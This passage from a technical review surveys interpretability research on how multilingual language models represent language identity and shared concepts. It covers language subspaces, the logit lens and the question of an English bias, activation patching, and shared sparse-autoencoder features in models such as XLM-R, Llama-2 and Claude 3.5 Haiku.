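Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on XLM-R in 88 languages. They altered the hidden states at one layer at a time and counted how many predicted tokens belonged to the target language's vocabulary. Shifting the states by the difference in averages and flattening directions that the target language hardly uses raised this share from 10% to 47%. The share was above zero before the change because vocabularies overlap. The share belonging to the original language fell from 75% to 21%. They counted only the language of the tokens, so their result gives little evidence of whether the predictions kept their meaning.

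### Language-identity subspaces

Gonen and colleagues looked for every direction in mBERT's space that helps to identify the language, rather than a single average point per language. They used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the language from the vectors, then removes the directions the classifier relies on by projecting the vectors onto the space perpendicular to them. The procedure repeats with a new classifier, which must rely on other directions. After 20 rounds on text from TED talks in 15 languages, the removed directions made up a language-identity subspace. Each vector v is then the sum of v_lang, which lies in the subspace, and v_lex, which is perpendicular to it.

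One experiment grouped last-layer vectors into as many clusters as there were languages and scored how well the clusters matched the languages, with 100% for a perfect match. The score was 80.5% for the original vectors, 90.4% for the part inside the subspace and 11.4% for the part outside it.

Removing the subspace also changed what mBERT predicted. Gonen and colleagues removed it from the hidden states of English sentences and from the output embeddings. The share of English words among the top 50 predictions fell from 76.7% to 32.5%. For the word "mother", predictions such as "father" and "native" disappeared from the top ten, and the Russian, Greek and Persian words for "mother" entered it. The average similarity between the original word and the top ten predictions hardly changed (0.471 before, 0.438 after), so the removal did not simply add noise. But the most likely prediction was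 still English 86.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% before.

Chang and colleagues tested whether different languages use the same directions once their averages are removed. They used about 262,000 token vectors per language to find the directions in which each language varies most. For the typical language, 335 of XLM-R's 768 dimensions accounted for most of the variation. When they projected one language's hidden states onto its own directions, XLM-R predicted masked tokens only slightly less well. Performance fell sharply when they projected the states onto another language's directions, centered on that other language's average. When they kept the original average and changed only the directions, the loss in the middle layers was moderate.

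Comparing the spaces directly gave a similar result. In layers 6 to 11, the difference between two centered languages was on average about as large as the difference made by rotating one language's space by less than five degrees. For Spanish and Chinese at layer 8, the equivalent rotation was two degrees.

None of this shows that words and their translations have similar vectors. Chang and colleagues compared unpaired web text, so their result would be identical if "Hund" and "Katze" swapped vectors. They note that an axis could look alike in two languages but encode different features, so they also searched for axes with a known meaning. On axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, tokens grouped by part of speech regardless of language. This is good evidence of sharing, because XLM-R receives no part-of-speech labels. Other language-neutral axes encoded a token's position in the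 text, which is less surprising, since the model adds the same position embeddings in every language.

The axes that best separate languages grouped them loosely by family in the middle layers, and more by script in the early layers and the last one. Axes fitted at layer 8 separated the languages in almost the same way at layers 5 to 9. Chang and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated how similar the languages' spaces are, because 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European and only two are African.

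### Separable languages in decoder models

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied whether language directions are independent of each other in three decoders: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used four Germanic and four Romance languages, which make 28 pairs. For each pair, such as English and French, they averaged the differences between the output embeddings of words that translate each other. They then compared two such directions a and b by

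⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance of the output embeddings over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance stops directions in which all tokens vary a lot from dominating the result. A value near 0 suggests that a model could change one language contrast without affecting the other.

Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common had an overlap near 0. That alone is weak evidence, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge, because almost any two directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. Some overlaps come from spelling conventions. For example, directions involving German overlapped with one for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns.

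Marinov and colleagues also report that the four languages of each family form the corners of a tetrahedron-like shape. This is less informative than it sounds, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form such a shape. The shape was also roughly perpendicular to the direction representing the family as a whole. This is more informative, because we would expect it if the model encodes "Germanic" separately from "Dutch rather than Swedish". The study covers only Indo-European languages in the Latin alphabet. Adding the directions to a model's internal states changed the odds of individual tokens but gave little control over longer output.

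Directions taken from hidden states can give stronger control. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) pushed Qwen 3.5-2B along a single direction at layer 18 while it was answering in English, and 99.4% of the characters it produced were Chinese. A push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%. So models use at least some of the language information that a classifier can detect.

### How large the remainder is

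Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured all the terms of the sum in the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The study used the smallest version, with 600 million parameters, and 101 basic concepts such as "water", "night" and "die" in 135 languages. Every concept occurs in every language, so the total variation splits exactly into a share for concepts, a share for languages and a remainder:

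| Input to the encoder | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| The word inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

Each foreign word was placed in the same English sentence, "I saw a {word} near the river". This removed most of the language term but hardly changed the remainder, so much of what marks a token's language can depend on its neighbours.

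Mathewson also divided the average distance between concepts by the average distance between translations of one concept. For words alone, this ratio was 1.15, slightly above the 1.01 that shuffled concepts give. Subtracting each language's own average raised it to 2.46. Subtracting one common average from all languages raised it to 1.76, so nearly half of the gain came from moving the origin. Spelling cannot explain the result, because the ratio rose to 2.60 when Mathewson measured the distance between translations only across languages with different scripts.

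The remainder is partly systematic. If a language's word for "man" deviates from the position the sum predicts, its word for "woman" tends to deviate in the same direction. For words on their own, the average cosine between such deviations was 0.23 for 15 related pairs and about 0 for unrelated pairs. One shift per language is therefore too simple, and a separate shift for each group of related concepts would probably fit better.

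NLLB-200 learned from translated sentences, and its decoder has to produce the right translation from the encoder's output, whatever the source language. Training directly rewards the encoder for representing translations alike, so the study can't show that shared representations arise without translated training data. The encoder also receives a tag naming the source language with every input, and the identical tag on all German inputs could by itself produce a constant shift in German vectors.

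The sum fits less well in general-purpose decoders. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined four of them, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on mathematics problems in eleven languages. For each problem they computed v, the difference between the hidden states of two translations at the last token of the prompt. If the remainder were zero, v would be the same for every problem in a given pair of languages. Eleven averages differ from each other in at most ten directions, and those ten would contain all of v. Punglia and colleagues measured the share they actually contain,

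ρ = |Uᵀv|² / |v|²,

where the columns of U are the ten directions. They fitted the directions on one collection of problems, MATH, and tested them on another, MGSM. In the middle layers, where ρ was lowest, it was between 24.0% and 44.8%, depending on the model. Ten directions chosen to follow the changes within individual problems did slightly better, at 29.6% to 46.2%. More directions help: in one model, tested on held-out MATH problems, going from 10 to 100 raised the share from 47.9% to 74.0%, while 100 random directions contained 2.8%.

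Even these shares may overstate how much the directions relate to language. In two of the four models, the ten directions in which hidden states vary most, chosen without language labels, contained more of v than the directions based on language averages.

Punglia and colleagues then removed each set of directions and trained a new linear classifier on the remainder. It still identified the language correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Logistic regression does no better than chance when the averages are equal, so the languages' averages on MGSM must still have differed after the removal, probably because the directions came from a different collection. A language's average on competition problems does not fully match its average on the grade-school problems in MGSM, and a classifier can use even a small difference if it is consistent. The clustering used by Gonen and colleagues is less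 sensitive, because it reveals only differences that are large compared with the rest of the variation.

### Information that no linear method finds

Suppose English vectors lie at −3 and 3 in equal numbers along some axis, while all German vectors lie at 0. Both languages average 0, so centering has no effect and logistic regression learns nothing from the axis. But distance from zero identifies the language perfectly. XLM-R appears to have such axes, along which vectors vary in one language but hardly at all in another. Chang and colleagues found that setting hidden states to the target language's average along these axes produced more target-language tokens than shifting alone.

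It is less clear whether removing such information would damage the content. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) examines encoders that handle both images and text. Removing language information with a linear method reduced a linear language classifier to chance and changed retrieval accuracy by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so retrieval did not depend on the linear part of language identity. A non-linear method made retrieval worse, yet a classifier could still identify the language at least 65% of the time. Retrieval may have worsened because language and content are entangled, or just because the method added noise, and the paper does not establish which.

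Gonen and colleagues argue that mBERT encodes most translation information non-linearly. Besides shifting vectors, they prompted the model with sentences such as "The word 'dog' in German is:" followed by a masked token. The top prediction was the correct translation 44.9% of the time, over four times as often as with vector shifting.

That comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. A single shift per language is the most restrictive linear method, and the map Libovický and colleagues fitted shows how much a more flexible one can recover, at least for sentences. The question also passes through all twelve layers of mBERT, while the shift uses only the output embeddings, so some of the knowledge behind the right answer may be in the weights of those layers rather than in the word's vector.

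## What the middle layers of decoder models encode

In a decoder, language identity matters for the output as well as the input, because the next token has to be in the right language. A Llama model asked to translate a French word into Chinese must select a Chinese token at some layer. Researchers have found that in models trained mostly on English text, the hidden states before that layer often correspond most closely to English words, even when neither the input nor the output is in English.

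### The logit lens

A decoder turns its last hidden state h into a prediction by comparing it with one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. After a normalisation step, token t gets a score, or logit, zₜ = uₜ · h, where uₜ is the token's output vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ).

Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so the states have the same number of dimensions at every layer. We can take the state after layer 40 of 80 and put it through the same formula, which gives a probability for every token as if the model ended there. This method is called the logit lens, and a blogger writing as "nostalgebraist" introduced it in 2020. It needs no training, but it assumes that hidden states from the middle of the model can still be meaningfully compared with the output vectors.

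### Llama-2's detour through English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2. The model's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though the Chinese portion is still 2.6 billion tokens.

The experiment required prompts with one obvious next token that belongs to one language. The translation prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations in quotation marks, then gave a fifth French word, such as "fleur", and ended just after the opening quotation mark for its translation. The correct next token is 花 ("flower"). In a second task the model had to repeat a Chinese word, and in a third it had to supply a word from its description. All 139 Chinese words were single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could read the probabilities of 花 and "flower" directly at every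 layer.

In the largest Llama-2, which has 70 billion parameters, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the prediction is spread. In the first 40 layers it is close to its maximum, which is about 15 bits for 32,000 tokens, so the lens gives almost no information about those layers. Token energy measures how closely a hidden state lines up with the output vectors in general, relative to how closely those vectors line up with each other.

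The two smaller versions of Llama-2 behaved similarly on the translation and description tasks. On the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English. In most other languages, English still came first, perhaps because many of the German, French and Russian words were split into several tokens.

### Translation or a biased concept space

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama-2 as representing concepts that belong to no language. In their account, English words lie closer to this "concept space" because the model saw so much English in training. They prefer this reading to one in which Llama-2 translates into English, finds the answer and translates it back. There may also be no general answer, since what the middle layers represent could depend on the model and the task.

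The lens alone can't be used to distinguish between the first two readings. An example that adds numbers to a sketch by Wendler and colleagues shows why. Let the first coordinate represent language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second the concept of a flower, and the third anything else the model encodes. The output vector of "flower" is (−1, 2, 0) and that of 花 is (1, 1, 0), so the English word has a larger component along the concept axis. If these are the only two tokens, the lens gives the following results.

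| Hidden state | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 5): concept, no language | 6 | 3 | "flower", 95% |
| (−2, 3, 5): concept, English | 8 | 1 | "flower", over 99% |
| (4, 3, 0): concept, Chinese | 2 | 7 | 花, over 99% |

The first state has no language component, yet the lens shows an English word. The third coordinate, however large, does not affect either score.

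Wendler and colleagues base their preference on token energy, which stays low until layer 70. Before then, most of each hidden state points in directions that matter little for choosing the next token. These directions could hold a concept space, but low token energy does not show what they contain. A model that did translate into English would also need such directions to represent the context and the target language.

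Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models each generate 720 sentences of open-ended text and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four.

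Most of the words that appeared first in English were nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English before the French words, but "du" ("of the") did not appear in English first. This pattern fits better with layers that determine the content first, with the grammar added later in the target language, than with a model that composes an English sentence and then translates it. Such a model would presumably produce English function words as well. Schut and colleagues instead conclude that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English.

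Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their hidden states. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from the output language, which they take as evidence against a universal space. But English vectors may be less noisy because the models have seen more English. Experiments that swap states between prompts can test the concept reading more directly. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses them to argue for language-independent concept representations.

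### Models that favour other languages

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model maps different kinds of input, including languages, code and images, into one shared space. They add that the model's dominant training language "scaffolds" this space, so we can partly read it through words of that language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region integrates meaning from the separate senses.

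One study compared 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models. The models represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama-2 and Llama-3, for Baichuan-2, whose dominant training language is Chinese, and for BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

The logit lens gave different results for these models. When Llama-3 processed Chinese Wikipedia text, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token itself from layer 17 until layer 31. Baichuan-2's intermediate states favoured Chinese tokens when it processed English text. In BLOOM, no language clearly dominated, and the top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

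BLOOM is difficult to explain under the translation reading. Its middle layers represent translations similarly, but the lens doesn't show a language that the model could be translating into. The lens may work badly on BLOOM, but the similarity between translations would still need another explanation.

Models also process code through something like English. At the commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next. Wu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model represents the continuation of a list, for which "and" is the nearest English word.

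Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, varied the training languages more systematically by comparing three 13-billion-parameter models on Japanese:

| Model | Training text | Favoured in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, then a further 100 billion tokens, 90% Japanese | English and Japanese |
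| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | mainly Japanese |

LLM-jp's middle layers gave Japanese a higher probability than English when the model had to produce Chinese, and the reverse when it had to produce French. A single internal working language cannot explain this. The concept reading can, if the hidden state has already moved partway towards the target language and the nearest well-trained language gets the highest probability at that point. Swallow departed from this pattern in one case, translation between French and Chinese, where Japanese was more probable when the target was French.

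The dominant language may influence the content of an answer as well as its wording. Zhong and colleagues asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, where the answer is April. On such questions, they report, the middle layers first favour answers from the culture of the latent language, and later layers correct them. They tested only a small set of questions, but a bias of this kind would mean more than that the concept space lies closer to English words.

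### What the logit lens cannot show

The lens always produces a distribution over the vocabulary, so it can only show a state that belongs to no language as tokens from particular languages or as a very diffuse distribution. It also misses information that only later layers use.

The tuned lens is meant to correct for the difference between middle and final layers. For each layer, it learns a linear map plus a constant shift that predicts the final state from that layer's state. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because training the map to reproduce a Chinese output could make it turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese one, which would hide the effect they were looking for.

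*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* compares the logit lens and the tuned lens with a third method that does not use the vocabulary. This method fits one cluster of hidden states per language at each layer, then estimates which cluster a new state came from. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave the most weight to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the languages of the task. In Llama 3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed English prominently between half and three quarters of the way through the model, while the clusters already favoured the language of the prompt.

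The cluster method is restricted in a similar way to the lens, because it must divide its probability among a fixed list of languages. An even spread over many languages can come from a language-neutral state or from one that resembles none of the clusters. Closeness to a language's cluster also does not mean that the model uses that language to represent content. For example, a state can carry a strong French marker and a concept whose nearest output word is English.

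Markers of language identity survive in the middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* found that Llama 3.2 1B has language clusters and that classifiers could recover language identity at every layer of the model in a test with over 200 languages. This model has no "concept space" if the term means a space with no trace of language. The concept reading requires only that content be represented the same way across languages, even if language identity is represented too.

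One way around the problem is to track an answer that looks the same in every language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked the correct numerical answers to mathematics problems through the layers of reasoning models. The answer's rank rose in a similar way across languages, although accuracy differed. This suggests that the computation has similar stages in each language, but not that the states at those stages are the same.

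### Shared features and shared neurons

Another approach is to break the hidden states into features and identify which languages activate them. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20% and trained one more model without English.

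A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward parts of a model using features of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature f, let p_l be the share of its activations that occur in language l, after sampling the languages equally. Its multilingual score is

H(f) = −Σ_l p_l log p_l,

which they rescale so that a feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was the same in the model without English, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Sharing in the middle layers therefore does not depend on English, or on any dominant language. In models with only four layers, all layers scored about the same.

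In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language. These features look like concepts, but the researchers explain that the transcoder they used reproduces the model only imperfectly, and that tracing its features gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

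A feature can also have a high multilingual score without representing a concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inspected the features that several models shared most consistently across six languages. Many were active at the punctuation just before a numerical answer, on the verb that introduces it ("is", "ist", "es"), or at the start of a reasoning step. Some features with high scores may therefore represent the layout of a text.

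The same doubt applies to individual neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies 20 open models in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. It defines a neuron as a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. A neuron counts as related to a language if setting it to zero changes the model's output by more than a threshold for every sentence in that language. Neurons related to all six languages are "shared". A language's other related neurons are "exclusive", although the formula also counts a neuron related to five languages as exclusive.

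The shared and exclusive groups each contained very roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation of a model family to the next, as did scores on multilingual tests. The average correlation between the two within families was 0.92, but some families contain only three models, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points. Switching off either group made the models much worse at predicting text, while switching off equally many random neurons had little effect. In later generations, the damage per shared neuron also grew relative to the damage per exclusive neuron.

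Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought beyond any language. Their results show that newer models rely more on neurons shared across languages. But a model that translated everything into English would also use its English neurons for all six languages, and those neurons would count as shared. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* reports an earlier finding by Tang and colleagues (2024) that English has significantly fewer language-specific neurons than other languages. This would be expected whether models think in a language-independent way or translate into English.

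### The English bias in recent models

The bias is weaker but still present in models with more multilingual training. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* tested translation between languages other than English. English answers stayed fairly probable across Llama-2's layers, were less probable in Aya 23, and were least probable in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) looked at the first token of models' written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese.

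The best evidence from recent models comes from an intervention by Qian and Scherrer (2026) in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They selected texts that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time.

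In six of their comparisons, the successful run translated into English and the failing run into another language. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the state at layer 16 turned most outputs into English in five of these six. Copying also made the output more similar to the correct English translation than the unaltered output was, by 8.0 points out of 100 at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16. A state from the translation of a different text had the same effect, so at layer 16 the state carried over the language but no particular content. From layer 17 on, a state from the same text worked better than one from a different text. The same happened on a multiple-choice reading test, where copying the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions never did much better than chance.

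To separate closely related languages, they copied states from prompts asking for Swedish into prompts asking for Norwegian. This took effect only around layer 24 and changed at most 12% of the outputs. The order was the same in all three models:

| Model | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Related languages separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | layer 16 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
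| Qwen3.5 9B (32 layers) | layer 18 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | layer 13 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as an English default, but in these tests the copied state came from a prompt that requested English. The copying shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for Swedish, but it doesn't establish that a model translating from Kashmiri to Chinese passes through English unprompted. Their evidence for that claim is a logit-lens check, which agrees with their layer map but has the usual limits of the lens.

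The signal for English appears before any content, which fits poorly with the idea that the model first works out an answer in English and then translates it. The signal looks more like a general bias towards English words. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's state, and the content may already have been present at earlier tokens.

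## Experiments that replace, remove or amplify internal states

Translations can have nearby internal states without being interchangeable, for example when later layers don't use what the states share. Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 1, 0), "cat" as (−1, −1, 0), "Hund" as (1, 0, 1) and "Katze" as (−1, 0, −1). "Hund" is the German word nearest to "dog" because translations have the same first coordinate. But if later layers use only the second coordinate in English text and only the third in German text, the shared coordinate has no effect and the state for "Hund" cannot replace the state for "dog". Two states can also be far apart and still be interchangeable, as long as they differ only in directions that later layers don't use.

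To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and see what happens to the output. They can replace a state with one from another run, or remove or amplify part of it.

### Moving a concept between prompts

Activation patching is the replacement method, and Qian and Scherrer's copying experiments are an example of it. The researcher runs a model on a source prompt and a target prompt, and at a chosen layer sets

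h_target(i) = h_source(k),

where i and k are token positions. The remaining layers then process the altered target run as usual. If the output changes, something in the copied state caused the change. Both runs normally use the same model, since patching between separately trained models first requires a map between their spaces.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a later version of *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, patched Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In their main illustration, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt starts with five worked examples. They copied the state of the prompt's last token, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts:

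| Layer of the copied state | Favoured output | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon") | from the target prompt | from the target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon") | from the target prompt | from the source prompt |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book") | from the source prompt | from the source prompt |

In the middle band, the model translated the target prompt's word into the source prompt's language. So by layer 12 the last token's state specifies the output language but not yet the concept. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in newer models. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the opposite.

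This order applies only to the last token. In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues copied the state of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book", a combination that never dominated in the first experiment. This happened when the copying began at any layer from 0 to 15. The concept is therefore already available at the word's own token while the last token's state contains only the output language.

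Even so, the state copied from the German word might represent something like "the German word for book", and Llama might use a separate mechanism to translate between each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the word's state over several source prompts. If each state is the sum of a language term and a content term, as in the simple model behind centering, averaging blends the language terms and leaves the content term unchanged. But if concept and language are inseparable, the average should be an incoherent mixture, and a mechanism that translates only from German should fail on it.

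Researchers averaged internal states over five prompts whose input words were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above the level they got from a single source prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the gain seems to come from combining languages and not just from averaging out noise. Other models, including Llama 2 70B and the more multilingual Aya 23, showed the same improvement.

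This is good evidence that concepts are partly interchangeable across languages, but it has two weaknesses. First, one of the five input words was in Chinese, the language of the answer, so the average contained some information about the word the model had to produce. Second, the test rules out only a strong form of entanglement. If the German and Spanish states for "book" had half their content in common, that half would remain after averaging and might be enough for the model to pick the right word.

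The averaged states contain more than the choice of a word, though. When Dumas and colleagues inserted them into a prompt that asks for a definition, Llama 2 wrote definitions that matched a reference dictionary about as closely as when they asked it about the word directly. The states worked about equally well whether they came from translation or definition prompts.

### When concepts become interchangeable during training

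*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The averages left out English and both languages of the target prompt, which removes the problem with the Chinese input word. In one example, the target prompt asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". If the model receives an averaged state for "mill" and answers "moulin", the French word for "mill", it has expressed the concept in a language that was left out of the average.

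The study used 398 nouns with human translations. It counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. For most language pairs, patching produced the intended word at least as often as asking for its translation did, even early in training.

Körner and colleagues found that when the output was English, states from an English-to-English copying task had an early lead, but averages over other languages were not far behind. When the output was Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better. This is evidence against the idea that a model learns concepts separately in each language and merges them later, which predicts that the averages would work badly at early checkpoints while the English states would work well.

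"Early" is imprecise here because EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, over 4 trillion tokens of training, and separate concepts could have merged before the first checkpoint. The training data also included translated sentences throughout. Körner and colleagues got supporting results from OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on English data and learned other languages by accident.

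When they read the outputs by hand, they found that patching sometimes raised the score by selecting a meaning or discouraging copying, rather than by making the model better at translating. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado", which the dataset counts as wrong, but answered "attorney" after patching. The other languages in the average have different words for the two meanings, so averaging removes the ambiguity. Patching also stopped the model from copying words that look English, such as the French "tour" ("tower"). The improvement that Dumas and colleagues found could partly have the same cause.

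Patching worked less well for rare words. For Spanish and French, it made more mistakes than ordinary translation on the rarest words. Gains were also larger when the output language was English rather than Chinese, and smallest for Russian. Körner and colleagues suspect that this reflects how well the model has learned to turn shared concepts into words of each language.

### Shared features for grammar

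Both patching studies of concepts used only nouns, or words that are easy to picture. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked instead at grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break a hidden state x into simpler parts:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + ε.

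Each vᵢ is a direction in the space, called a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this state. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so that each state is the sum of a few features that people can often interpret.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained such autoencoders on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each grammatical property, they also trained a separate linear classifier on the same layer for each of up to 23 languages, then estimated which features influence each classifier most. The top 32 features for a property overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

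They then removed features and tested the classifiers again. Average accuracy in Llama-3 fell to 61% without the features that mattered in at least two languages. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%. Removing features that mattered in only one language lowered it much less.

These percentages measure the classifiers, not Llama's use of grammar. A classifier can depend on a feature that Llama never uses when it generates text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifiers did not have a similar effect on the text.

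Their translation experiment addresses this by amplifying features in the model itself. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single feature to a multiple of its highest normal strength. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed its other properties. For some properties, one feature was not enough. The required strength differed between languages, and some outputs degenerated. The experiment shows that the model responds to these features in several languages. Because the strengths were usually far outside the normal range, it does not show how much the model relies on these features in ordinary text.

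### Replacing the task, the word or the language

In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues did more than list the features that are active when the model gives the opposite of "small". They split the computation into three parts (the operation, the word it applies to, and the output language) and replaced each in turn:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
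| "opposite" | "synonym", from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| language | another language's features | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two replacements worked in English, French and Chinese, although the new features always came from English. This is better evidence of shared representations than finding the same features active in each language, because features from one language had the intended effect in another.

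The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before they took effect, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. For the reported result, the researchers set them to six times their original strength. The need for such strong amplification suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism and had to override the rest. Of the 27 features they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in their simplified diagrams of all three.

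English also had a privileged role. Features that promote the idea of "large" acted more directly on the English word than on its translations, which depended more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation. This fits logit lens results from other models, in which the middle layers decode to English words.

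Harrasse and colleagues switched the output language near the end of the model instead. In the late layers of their small models, they found a few features per language that are active on 50–100% of that language's tokens. They set one language's features to zero and added another's. The word in the new language moved up considerably in the model's ranking of predictions, but it usually became the top prediction only after further changes or a search for the right strengths.

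A language that dominates the training data has fewer of these always-active features, which again suggests that it serves as a default. Yet even models trained on equal amounts of each language remained better at English. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained their models further in Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, which turn shared representations into words. They also found that the tokenizer often cuts Arabic words into small fragments, and the model uses up to its first three layers to put them back together. The gap seems to depend less on the shared middle layers than on how the model converts text to and from shared representations.

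A related method finds a single vector for a whole task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) started with lists of English words and their French translations, then shuffled the French words so that the lists no longer demonstrated translation. Next, they patched individual attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, by copying a head's average output on the correct lists into the model's run on a shuffled list. If this raises the probability of the right translation, the head carries information about the task. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect.

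Laiyk and colleagues extracted vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word lists. Adding one of these vectors to a hidden state makes the model more likely to translate a word, even if the prompt contains no examples. In tests on 120 English words, correct translations moved up the model's ranking on average in all ten languages they tried, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Gemma 2 2B, the words that gained most after "wallet" included the Chinese 钱包 and the Portuguese "carteira".

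The vector therefore seems to represent translation in general more than translation into French. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten attention heads that contribute to it are the same for different target languages. But the source language was always English, so the study cannot show whether the same vector would work for translation from another language, such as Hindi. The study also counts a word's move from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 as a large improvement, although the model would still almost never produce that word.

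### Translation without a route for every pair of languages

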